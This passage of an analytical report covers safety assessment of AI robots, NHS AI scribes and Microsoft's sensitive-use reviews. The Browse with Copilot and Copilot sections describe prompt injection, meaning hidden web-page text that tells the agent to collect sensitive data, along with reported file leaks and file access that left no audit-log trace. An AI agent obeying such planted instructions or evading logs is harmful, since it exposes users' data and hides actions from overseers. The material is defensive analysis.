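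Additional training is a harder problem because the model on the production line may differ from the one the developer first tested. Infobae quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the models improved greatly after a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the Mercedes-Benz factory. The developer's failure data would apply only in part to the changed model, and whoever did the extra training would have to repeat the relevant tests.

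Developers also need to notice when a new ability creates hazards that their older analysis didn't cover. The ER 2 card says that the impact assessment and risk analysis for Gemini Robotics 1.5 remain relevant. Much of that work probably still applies, since fire and hot liquids are as dangerous as before. But Google DeepMind's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body for work at a table. The 2026 models can make the robot walk, so it can fall on someone or block an exit.

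The largest obstacle is that no developer could analyse every possible job one by one. According to UA.News, Parada has acknowledged a related trade-off between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different tasks. A developer could reduce the problem by writing safety manuals only for the combinations of robot and job it has tested. Google DeepMind could begin with Apollo 2 sorting metal brackets, because the robot and task are already specified and there are results from two factories.

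## AI note-taking in the NHS, where a safety case is required

An AI scribe listens to a clinician's conversation with a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note or letter. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before saving it in the patient's record. Many scribes run on a general-purpose language model, so their makers are often integrators, like a robot maker that uses Gemini. In England, though, two national standards require a safety case from both the scribe's manufacturer and the organisation that uses it.

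### The two clinical safety standards

DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and other organisations that deploy them. The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, according to the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* by NHS England, which oversees the health service in England.

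Under both standards, the organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may judge the evidence for each control, review the documents and run workshops to find hazards. The organisation also keeps a hazard log and summarises its safety case in a clinical safety case report.

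A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but each customer has to write its own, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. The same AI scribe may transcribe speech accurately in a quiet consulting room but miss many words in an emergency department. The manufacturer also has to review its safety case when it changes the product or learns of an incident.

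NHS England says health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than the legal requirement Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Under laws that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026, future versions could require compliance, including from IT suppliers. NHS England's consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026. In eleven focus groups held beforehand, manufacturers, health organisations and safety specialists supported keeping the standards mandatory but said the standards did not deal adequately with AI.

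### An omitted drug in the hazard log

Suppose a patient tells her GP that last week a hospital put her on apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The scribe leaves this out of the note and the GP does not notice. A month later another doctor reads the note and prescribes an anti-inflammatory painkiller, which makes serious bleeding more likely in someone taking apixaban.

The guidance that accompanies the standards includes an example scale for rating such a hazard. Severity runs from minor to catastrophic, likelihood runs from very low to very high, and a grid converts the pair into a risk score from 1 to 5. The death or permanent disability of one patient counts as "major". The ratings below are illustrative:

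| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a drug the patient says she takes |
| Possible harm | A later prescription causes serious bleeding |
| Causes | The speech software mishears the name, the model leaves it out of the summary, or the template has no place for drugs started elsewhere |
| Severity | Major |
| Initial likelihood | Medium, for a risk score of 3 |
| Manufacturer's controls | Software compares the transcript with the draft and highlights any drug that appears in only one of them |
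| Practice's controls | The GP reads the list of drugs back to the patient and adds new ones to the medication record, where the prescribing software can check for interactions |
| Residual likelihood | Very low, for a risk score of 2 |

The manufacturer's comparison would also catch an invented drug, because the drug would appear in the draft but not in the transcript. Ben Jeeves, a chief clinical information officer, calls such inventions hallucinations and gives the example of a test result that nobody discussed. But the comparison cannot catch a drug name that the speech software misheard, because the correct name would be missing from both texts. Reading the list back to the patient would catch this error.

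The practice has to know that the manufacturer is relying on it to do this. Concentric, which makes software for recording patients' consent, shows one way to pass on the information in its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. The template's hazard log marks the controls that the hospital must supply, and the hospital copies them into its own safety case. These entries serve much the same purpose as a car supplier's assumptions of use.

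A score of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. If the team rated the residual likelihood "low" instead of "very low", the score would stay at 3, and the practice could accept the risk only if reducing it further was impractical. The decision therefore depends on how well the team can tell a low likelihood from a very low one.

Suppose the scribe omits a newly mentioned drug in 1 of 200 notes, the clinician misses 1 in 4 of these omissions, and 1 in 500 of the missed omissions causes serious harm. This would result in one case of serious harm per 400,000 notes. A small practice might reasonably call this very unlikely, but a health service that produced 100 million notes a year would expect 250 cases. The assumption that clinicians miss only 1 omission in 4 may also be too optimistic. Clinicians will probably find it harder to spot a missing drug than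 a wrong one, because nothing on the page draws attention to it, and a tired doctor at the end of a clinic may have forgotten that the patient mentioned it.

*Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, by Safehand, a consultancy that trains safety officers, reports widespread confusion about the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns in NHS England's template. If a team's initial rating already assumes that the GP will check the note, the team cannot count that check again as a reason to lower the rating.

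### How often the drafts are wrong

The best-known figures come from Tortus, a British company that makes a scribe used in the NHS. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians check, sentence by sentence, 450 AI-drafted notes from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Of the notes' 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support, and the clinicians classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also found 1,712 omissions, equal to 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and classed 286 of them as major.

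Errors look rarer when counted per sentence than per note, and a doctor has to check the whole note. The 191 hallucinations work out at about 0.4 per note and the major omissions at about 0.6. Some notes probably contained several errors, so the share of notes affected would be lower. The experiments also included poor prompts that the company would not use in a product it sold. With better prompts, major errors fell below the rates other researchers had reported for notes written by people.

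That last comparison matters because doctors forget things too, so a hospital has to judge the scribe against its current notes. But Tortus staff ran the study on their own system, and its results may not apply to other scribes, newer models or noisy wards. A hospital could measure its own error rate by having clinicians compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings before anyone corrects them. It would also have to check the saved notes to find out which errors reach the patient's record.

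GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how hard it is to judge quality without such a count. GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit of London's Great Ormond Street children's hospital, evaluated the Tortus scribe in several phases. In simulated consultations, raters judged all the notes written with the scribe to be good or very good, compared with 43% of those written without it. In real clinics, the raters found no consistent improvement, and agreement between them was very poor. The unit therefore dropped the ratings from its largest trial and used surveys and interviews to assess quality.

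### What the manufacturer has to take on trust

The manufacturer of an AI scribe can learn a lot about the underlying model by feeding it recorded consultations, counting the errors for different accents and specialties, and comparing versions of the model. The manufacturer can also read the model developer's system card, but general tests of a model are unlikely to show how often it leaves a blood thinner out of a GP's note.

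DCB0129 makes the AI scribe's manufacturer responsible for the safety case, so a developer that only supplies the model does not have to write one. But like other integrators, the manufacturer usually cannot inspect the model's training data or confirm that a model on the developer's servers has stayed the same.

Updates cause the most practical difficulty. Tortus kept improving its product during the GOSH DRIVE trial, but a central switch locked each site to one version while it took part. This control works well for a study, but a hospital that uses a scribe for years will eventually have to accept a new version, and perhaps a new model.

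By the 3/n rule, clinicians would need 150 hours, at three minutes a note, to show that the new version invents a drug in fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes. A manufacturer could reduce the work by running the same stored consultations through both versions, using software to list the drugs in each note, and having clinicians review only the differences. This would reveal many new faults, but not faults that both versions share.

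In July 2026 NHS England and the medicines regulator wrote to hospital leaders about AI scribes. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), tells boards to ensure that contracts let them monitor performance and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model. It also asks them to have a process for reviewing new functions. A hospital can deal with the risks of a model update only if the manufacturer tells it about the update, and the manufacturer depends on the developer for that information.

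### When a scribe is also a medical device

On the day of that letter, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), its guidance on when a scribe counts as a medical device in Great Britain. Under this guidance, classification depends on the product's intended purpose. A scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, or if it drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself, is a device.

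An otherwise exempt scribe becomes a medical device if its manufacturer claims that its summaries guide diagnosis and improve patients' outcomes, even if the software has not changed. A disclaimer does not prevent this if the company makes medical claims elsewhere, which would be a problem for some consumer health chatbots. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to reconsider whether a product is a medical device every time they change it, because a language model makes it easy to add a function such as "generated insights".

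Before the MHRA's announcement, NHS England had been giving hospitals different advice. Version 2 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that using generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably make a scribe a medical device. To join NHS England's national list of suppliers, a company had to register its scribe in at least Class I, the lowest-risk class of device.

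The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects to the new position. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argue that it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. Their concern is reasonable, since a summary can leave out a drug as easily as a more ambitious tool can suggest a wrong one. But Class I registration gave little protection, because an outside body must certify only devices in Class IIa or above. The loss of the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor a device after sale may matter more.

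The two clinical safety standards apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. For a scribe that only summarises, they are now the main requirement to analyse its hazards in detail.

### Scribes in use without the documents

In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned in a letter that scribes which did not comply with the standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that he told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards.

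Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), guidance for the local medical committees that represent GPs, states that a practice must complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment before it uses a scribe. If it uses one that does not comply, the practice or the individual user is liable. Under NHS England's guidance, these rules also apply to pilots, which may last no more than four months.

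NHS England has since set up a registry of suppliers to make the checking easier. It listed 19 companies in March 2026, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). The suppliers certify themselves and upload their evidence. NHS England checks that the documents are complete but does not endorse the products, so a hospital still has to read the supplier's safety case and judge its quality.

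Safety cases are also missing for many NHS digital tools other than scribes. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations to ask how many digital tools they used and how many of those had safety cases. Among the tools with full data, 70.1% had no documented safety case from either the manufacturer or the organisation. In a slightly larger group of tools, 17.3% had a safety case from both. Some of the missing cases may exist in a supplier's files, and many of the tools are old systems that predate the standards. Two of the researchers had commercial interests in clinical safety services.

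The figures still cast doubt on whether a formal requirement leads to a safety analysis. Oskrochi and colleagues found that no central body tracks compliance. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, looked at electronic prescribing and similarly found no national oversight or enforcement of the digital safety standards. HSSIB adds in *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* that many hospital trusts lack the resources or skills to assess such software properly.

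Having a safety case doesn't guarantee good analysis. Oskrochi and colleagues did not judge the quality of the safety cases they counted, and they know of organisations that lightly edited a template or copied another organisation's case. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Still, 13 organisations reported safety cases for every tool they used, including one with 50 tools, so a hospital with a moderate number of systems can comply.

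### The largest NHS evaluation

GOSH DRIVE ran the largest NHS evaluation of a scribe between May 2024 and April 2025. It covered 192 clinicians and 17,452 consultations with the Tortus scribe, in settings including hospitals, a GP practice, a mental health service and London's ambulance service. At five core sites, observers timed 104 clinicians, first working normally and then using the scribe. The other sites collected their own data.

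| Setting | Measure | Without the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five core sites | Median share of the consultation spent on direct care | 70.0% | 86.5% |
| Five core sites | Median length of a consultation | 18.4 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| Emergency department | Patients per clinician per shift | 9.10 | 10.36 |
| Ambulance service, by phone | Patients assessed per hour | 2.0 | 2.3 |
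| Ambulance crews | Average time at the scene before a hospital trip | 44 minutes | 41 minutes |

Direct care here means talking to, listening to or examining the patient without doing anything else. The increase in direct care was large and consistent, and clinicians also reported much less mental effort. Many said they could look at the patient instead of the screen. Patients were already very satisfied, and the scribe did not significantly change their overall satisfaction.

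The evidence on time is weaker. When GOSH DRIVE averaged the change for each clinician, consultations were 5.9% shorter, with a plausible range of about 2% to 10%. They had been 26% shorter in its earlier simulations, but their length had not changed in its first small trial with real patients. The observers' figures also leave out work that began after the patient had gone, so they don't include some of the time clinicians spent correcting drafts or some of the typing they would otherwise have done after the clinic.

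Clinicians were not randomly assigned to use the scribe. At the core sites, each clinician worked first without it and then with it, so other changes over time, such as clinicians getting used to the observer, could have affected the results. In the ambulance service's telephone hub, up to 11 pilot users were faster than colleagues who did not use the scribe, but they may already have been faster before the pilot. Ambulance crews spent less time at the scene but saw slightly fewer patients per shift, perhaps because other factors also affect how many patients they see.

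The most widely quoted results came from the emergency department, where 24 clinicians used the scribe. Their documentation time fell from 12 minutes per patient to about 6, saving 47 minutes a shift. York Health Economics Consortium, which analysed these data for GOSH DRIVE, estimated that the same gains across England's emergency departments would create capacity worth £658 million a year. It assumed that doctors could use 80% of the saved time to see more patients.

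A national forecast based on 24 clinicians at one hospital is unreliable, as the economists warn. The £658 million comes from valuing each extra patient at the average cost of an emergency visit, so it is not a cash saving. GOSH DRIVE also quotes 9,259 extra visits a day, which assumes that all 11,055 doctors work every day. With the 220 working days a year that the economists assume elsewhere, the average would be about 5,600. Even those extra visits would require enough nurses, scanners and beds, so a department with no free beds may gain little from faster notes.

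Some clinicians found the scribe slower because they kept returning to their old templates. Others worried that managers would fill the saved time with more patients. One said that typing the note helped her process what she had heard, a benefit that would be missed if time spent typing were counted only as wasted time.

### What randomised trials found

Randomised trials deal with several of these problems because chance decides who gets a scribe. Two American trials published in 2025 found smaller or less consistent time savings than the London emergency department did.

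*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, by Lukac, Turner and colleagues, describes a two-month trial that assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Both scribe groups reported modest improvements in workload or burnout. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, but the analysis included all visits, which helps explain the small effects.

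The second trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* by Afshar, Baumann and colleagues, involved 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. All of them eventually received an AI scribe, at start times assigned at random. Over 24 weeks, the scribe reduced time spent on documentation by about half an hour a day and lowered scores for work exhaustion.

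The two trials' results are more consistent on how clinicians feel than on how much time they save. Making clinicians feel better may be worthwhile even if a clinic sees no more patients. But clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who like a new tool may underrate their workload, so the time measured by software is stronger evidence than the surveys.

The difference between the results is large enough to matter for planning. A saving of 9.5% on a 12-minute note is just over a minute, while the London emergency department reported a saving of six minutes. The settings, products and ways of measuring time all differ, so neither figure can replace the other. An NHS trial that gave scribes to randomly chosen clinicians, and measured patients seen as well as time, would show which figure is closer for English hospitals.

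### What the safety work costs

Nobody appears to have measured how many staff hours these safety cases take, how long they delay the use of a scribe, or how they change its benefits. GOSH DRIVE comes closest, reporting that data protection and security checks took "a significant amount of time" at each site and that clinicians could not start until the checks were complete. But it doesn't give the hours or the length of the delay, and the safety assessment was only one part of the approval process.

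Suppose 24 emergency clinicians each save 47 minutes a shift and work 220 shifts a year. Together they would save about 4,100 hours a year. If the hospital's safety case took 200 hours of staff time, it would use about 5% of the first year's savings. A month's delay would lose more time, about 345 hours, so a hospital in this position would do better to give its safety officer enough time than to let the work wait in a queue.

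A GP practice writes far fewer notes, so it would take longer to recover the time spent on a safety case. If three doctors each write eight notes a day and save just over a minute on each, they gain about 100 hours a year, and a 200-hour safety case would take up the time saved in two years. The safety case could take much less time if the practice started from a good supplier's hazard log and from cases written by similar practices. Oskrochi and colleagues want hospitals to share their assessments for this reason. Each practice would still have to check whether its own rooms, patients and software differ from those in the shared case.

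Some of the work continues after approval. Careful review is one of the main controls against an omitted drug, and it takes time with every patient. If it added a minute to each of eight notes, the emergency clinicians' saving would fall from 47 minutes a shift to 39. A GP who saves only nine minutes a day would have almost none of that time left. If a manager then added more patients to the list, clinicians would have even less time for checking, and the hazard log's estimate of residual risk would be too low.

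Skipping the analysis also causes problems, though they may not appear until much later. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, a coding error in software that calculated patients' risk of heart disease went undiscovered or uncorrected from 2009 to 2016. It affected more than 260,000 people, and clinicians had to review patients whose risk had been miscalculated over those years. An AI scribe that regularly left one kind of drug out of its notes could create a similar backlog of patients to review, and the recordings needed to correct the notes might no longer exist.

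HSSIB began investigating AI scribes in hospitals in August 2026 and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that national work has focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients, and that routes for reporting AI incidents may be too underdeveloped to reveal new dangers. With little effort, NHS England could also begin to gather evidence on the burden and benefits of safety cases by asking each hospital to record the hours its safety case takes, the date it could otherwise have started using the scribe, and any hazard the work led it to fix.

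## Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

England's clinical safety standards require manufacturers of AI scribes to analyse the hazards of their products. Microsoft requires something similar of its own product teams, for products ranging from web browsers to radiology software. The company trains some models itself and builds other products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, on models from OpenAI, so it is sometimes a developer and sometimes an integrator. Its description of how it reviews individual uses of AI is the fullest from any large AI company.

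### From first idea to release

The rules are in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. The company revised it in 2022 and 2026. The public 2022 version (Microsoft, 2022) describes the steps in detail, though the 2026 revision may have changed some of them.

A product team starts with an impact assessment, usually while it is still deciding what the product should do. The team lists the intended uses, explains how the system would solve the problem in each one, and names the people it could affect and those who will oversee it. Reviewers have to approve the assessment before development starts. The team then updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

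Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines three classes of use that need special attention:

- **Restricted uses** are subject to specific limits, set by the company's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft added some to match the practices that the EU's AI Act bans, such as social scoring.
- **Sensitive uses** could have a significant effect on people or society. The team must report them to the Office of Responsible AI, which may impose further requirements.
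- **Unsupported uses** are foreseeable uses that the team did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

Microsoft treats an intended use or foreseeable misuse of an AI system as sensitive if it meets any of three criteria. The system could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first. It could cause serious physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might. Or it could restrict human rights, for example if cameras that analyse crowds discourage people from gathering.

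A Sensitive Uses team then works with the product team. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its members include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and a wider panel adds expertise in subjects such as human rights and privacy. The review produces requirements for that product, which often go beyond the general rules. Microsoft also uses a central red team, independent of the product teams, to test products it considers high-risk. Teams that build other products generally do their own red teaming.

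Before release, the team must set criteria for how well the system should perform and which errors are acceptable, and test the system against them. If people are supposed to supervise the system, the team must also test a nearly finished version to check that they can do so in realistic conditions.

A system that fails one of these supervision criteria may still be released, but the team must agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. For a sensitive use, the Office of Responsible AI also takes part. This flexibility makes sense for small shortfalls, but outsiders cannot see how large a shortfall the reviewers have accepted. The rule is stricter when the evidence does not support an intended use at all. The team must then either stop advertising that use and warn current customers, fix the problem, or withdraw the system.

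### Duties at each layer

The 2026 revision divides Microsoft's own AI into models, platforms on which customers build things, and finished applications. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) illustrates the division with MAI-Image-2, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures:

| Layer | Example | Safety work at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MAI-Image-2 | Filtering explicit violence and child abuse out of the training images, then testing the model with its safety filters |
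| Platform | Foundry, where customers can build the model into their own products | Filters on requests and pictures, with stricter ones for images of children, and documentation for customers |
| Application | Bing Image Creator | Checks on each prompt and finished picture, instructions that steer the model, and a way for users to report harmful content |

Some hazards show up only when testers use ordinary prompts. While testing the previous version, the team noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though the prompt didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive so that children would be less likely to appear in worrying scenes, and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

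Each layer has core requirements that always apply. The first core requirement is to find out what the technology can do and how people might use it, which determines which extra "scenario" requirements apply. Scenario requirements cover the most advanced models, agents that act on a user's behalf, and emotionally sensitive conversations. The requirements for emotionally sensitive conversations limit human-like behaviour and add protections for young people. Microsoft now has rules for this kind of use, which OpenAI was slow to add to its standard tests.

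The revised Standard also has a chapter on applications that Microsoft gets from other companies. Staff must consider how people will use and misuse the application in its new setting, and document the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. These are a deployer's duties, much like those of an English hospital that buys an AI scribe.

Microsoft's review is weakest for applications that customers build on its platform. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a clinic that builds a triage chatbot on the platform is responsible for the application's design and safety systems. Microsoft supplies documentation and tools, but the clinic has to do the use-based analysis, as does a factory that installs a robot running on Google's models. Microsoft does review the systems it builds to order for particular customers. These made up nearly 30% of recent sensitive-use cases,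 and about a fifth of them were in healthcare and the life sciences.

### The numbers and what they omit

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. That is about two sensitive-use reviews and ten generative AI reviews every working day. In 2024 it received just over 1,300 generative AI cases, so that part of the workload almost doubled in a year and a half. More than 30% of the sensitive uses involved agents or other software that acts with some autonomy.

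The two totals should not be added, because a generative AI product can also be a sensitive use. It is unclear how many of the cases ended in approval. In one place Microsoft describes the 2,500 as cases submitted for guidance, and in another as releases it assessed.

Microsoft's account of the release process omits how many products reviewers refused or teams withdrew, how long reviews took, how often they delayed a launch, and how many people did the work. Without these figures, it is unclear whether the 450 reviews were careful investigations or short meetings. A low refusal rate would not prove that the process was lax, since teams may drop bad ideas before submitting them or fix problems during review. But a count of the launches that were delayed or changed by reviewers would show whether reviewers have real power.

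Microsoft publishes some figures on problems after release. Its security centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. About 13% of those cases, or roughly 80, concerned harm from an AI system's output or behaviour, while 21% concerned the disclosure of information. But Microsoft does not match the cases to its earlier reviews, so it is impossible to calculate how often an approved product later went wrong.

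The central red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, so it probably didn't test most of the 2,500 products separately. The two counts cover different periods, and one operation on a model can help to protect many products. Even so, the company relies heavily on product teams to test their own work.

### Smart Impression

A radiology report ends with an "impression", a summary of the important findings and recommendations that guides the patient's later care. Smart Impression, part of the PowerScribe One set of tools for radiologists, drafts this summary from the findings the radiologist has recorded. Microsoft treated it as a sensitive use because it applies generative AI to medical decisions.

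The main risk reported from the review was that the draft might not match the findings. The team had both software and practising radiologists check each release for discrepancies, such as a draft that mentioned a finding absent from the report or left out where in the body a finding was. The location can matter because "a nodule in the left lung" is much more useful to a surgeon than "a nodule".

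The team then designed the product to meet the reviewers' requirements. Smart Impression stays off until the radiologist asks for a draft, which they can edit or discard. A message warns that the text came from AI and needs checking. The draft cannot enter the patient's record until the radiologist approves it.

Microsoft first released the tool to more than 100 American radiologists, who used it for 40,000 reports. In interviews, they said the drafts were acceptable for real work and saved time and mental effort. By the end of a later, wider preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits.

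These figures show that radiologists found the drafts useful, but not how many drafts were wrong. The acceptance rate would rise if the drafts improved or if radiologists checked them less carefully. The published account gives no error rate, either before or after the radiologist's check. To help improve the model, the team also used drafts that radiologists had accepted with few or no changes. If a radiologist missed an error, the team could have mistaken that draft for a good example.

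A better test than the acceptance rate would be to put known errors into a sample of drafts that aren't used for real patients, and count how many the radiologists catch. Suppose 1 draft in 100 leaves out an important finding. If radiologists notice 9 out of 10 such omissions, 1 report in 1,000 will still contain one. If they notice only half, 1 in 200 will. The 2022 Standard requires teams to check that human oversight works in realistic conditions, so the team may have run a test like this.

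### Browse with Copilot

Browse with Copilot lets an AI agent click, type and move between pages in Microsoft's Edge browser. Microsoft introduced it as an optional preview in October 2025, under the name Copilot Actions in Edge. The feature's most distinctive hazard is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the AI will read.

Microsoft's help page *Browse with Copilot* gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to order the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe page contains hidden text that tells Copilot to go to another site and collect sensitive information. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instructions as text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

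According to a short summary in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the Browse with Copilot team identified prompt injection and privacy as risks and had red teamers try realistic attacks. The summary gives no success rates. It also doesn't say whether the product went through a sensitive-use review, though it says the memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot did. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) acknowledges that researchers, including the company's own, had already used prompt injection to take control of early AI browsers.

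The team built in controls at several points in the attack:

| Stage of the attack | Control in the product |
|---|---|
| Copilot opens the recipe page | By default it can act freely only on a list of commonly trusted sites, and asks before using others |
| It reads the hidden text | Software looks for malicious instructions and marks the page's content as untrusted |
| It tries to open an unrelated site | A second model checks whether the site fits the task, and Copilot may ask the user before going on |
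| It tries to take or send something valuable | It cannot use saved passwords or payment details, and asks for the user's attention before actions such as buying or emailing |

When the preview began, Microsoft was still testing two more defences. One, called spotlighting, helps the model distinguish web content from the user's instructions. The other monitors activity inside the model for signs that it has drifted from its task. In 2026 the company listed spotlighting among the defences it had introduced.

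Several layers are better than one, but it is hard to calculate how much protection they give together. Suppose the filter misses 1 attack in 10, the model obeys 1 in 10 of those, and the relevance check misses 1 in 5 of the attacks the model obeys. Only 1 attack in 500 would succeed if these failures were independent. But an attacker can keep rewriting the hidden text until it gets past all three layers, then put the successful version on thousands of pages. Waymo's engineers rarely face this problem, because hazards such as wet roads do not adapt to a car's brakes.

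Some of the remaining risk comes from the browser. Copilot cannot use saved passwords, but if the user is already signed in to a site, Copilot is signed in too. An attacker might therefore not need a password to get into an email account that is already open. Microsoft suggests deleting cookies first or using a new browser profile, but few people will do either before a routine task such as ordering groceries.

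The help page also advises users not to use Copilot for banking or with card details, medical records or highly confidential data, and to watch it closely. This advice makes the limits clear, but close supervision removes much of the reason for having an agent. People may also get used to clicking "continue". Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) describes a stronger control for businesses. In a limited preview that began in May 2026, a company's IT department, rather than a hurried user, chooses the sites on which Copilot may act. This makes the operational design domain much narrower.

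### Problems that came to light later

Microsoft conducted a sensitive-use review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars at work. The reviewers identified hidden instructions as a key risk, and the product team tested for them and added safeguards. For example, Cowork needs approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures.

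PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* nevertheless reports that someone has demonstrated such an attack on Cowork, causing it to leak files. PromptArmor is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. If its account is right, Microsoft's reviewers identified the correct hazard, but the controls did not remove it. The reviewers may have known that some risk remained and accepted it. If Microsoft published any risk they accepted, customers could tell whether a weakness was expected.

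Outsiders found other faults in the Copilot family:

- Researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log that customers rely on to see who has read what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million other records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited this, and fixed the log.
- A specially made link could cause Copilot to send out a user's sensitive data, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Researchers at the security company Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026.
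- In July 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw that let websites give commands to Copilot on phones. Notebookcheck reports the company's statement that nobody had exploited it.

All complex software has security flaws, and these cases don't show how many others the reviews prevented. It is also unclear whether the relevant impact assessments mentioned these hazards. The missing log entries are the most worrying for a safety analyst, because other controls depend on logging. A hospital investigating a leak would have checked the log and wrongly concluded that nobody had opened the file.

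### Reviewing one's own products

Microsoft's reviewers, including the central red team, work for the company that wants to sell the product. The same conflict of interest arises when a company writes its own safety case, as Waymo does.

The process also depends on product teams describing their work correctly. Since the recent changes, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to decide which requirements apply. Automating this step is sensible with ten cases a day, and Microsoft has added quality checks. But if even 2% of 2,500 cases a year wrongly received lighter requirements, 50 products would miss the scrutiny they needed.

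Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general experience of AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological weapons. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that several of the company's products are also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor for this standard checks that a company has a sound system for managing risks, which is useful but does not establish that Smart Impression's drafts are accurate enough.

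The company's records may also miss harms that people don't notice. Microsoft reported that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. This may reflect good engineering, or it may reflect which problems get reported to an incident team. A security researcher who breaks into Copilot can report it, but if a radiologist approves a summary with a missing finding, neither the radiologist nor the patient knows that anything is wrong. To find such cases, Microsoft or its customers would have to re-examine a sample of approved reports.

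### What other companies disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all published something about risk in particular products or settings, but they say less about the steps every product must go through.

| Company | What it has described | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Doctors' testing of ChatGPT Health, and scores for conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance | Which results would have delayed a launch |
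| Google DeepMind | Tests of robots near people, and an impact assessment and risk analysis for an earlier robot model | Which hazards that analysis found for a given robot and workplace |
| Anthropic | A risk threshold that depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access | How staff review a new product whose risks fall below the threshold |
| Meta | Concrete scenarios in which its most advanced models could cause severe harm | How staff review an ordinary consumer feature |

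These companies may still review their products despite the gaps. Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they have other policies for the risks their frontier frameworks leave out. OpenAI arranged for doctors to test ChatGPT Health, so it almost certainly had some internal plan for the product.

A detailed public procedure does not prove that staff follow it well. Microsoft's Standard describes what should happen, and the company's case studies give its own account of what happened with a few products it chose, but readers cannot learn from either how a typical review went.

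Questionnaires are one way to learn about practices that companies have not published. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses one for its AI Safety Index, which grades leading AI companies on safety. The answers are a company's own account, and a company that does not reply may have a good process or none. The most useful questions would have answers that someone could later check, such as how many products reviewers sent back in the past year and who can overrule the reviewers.

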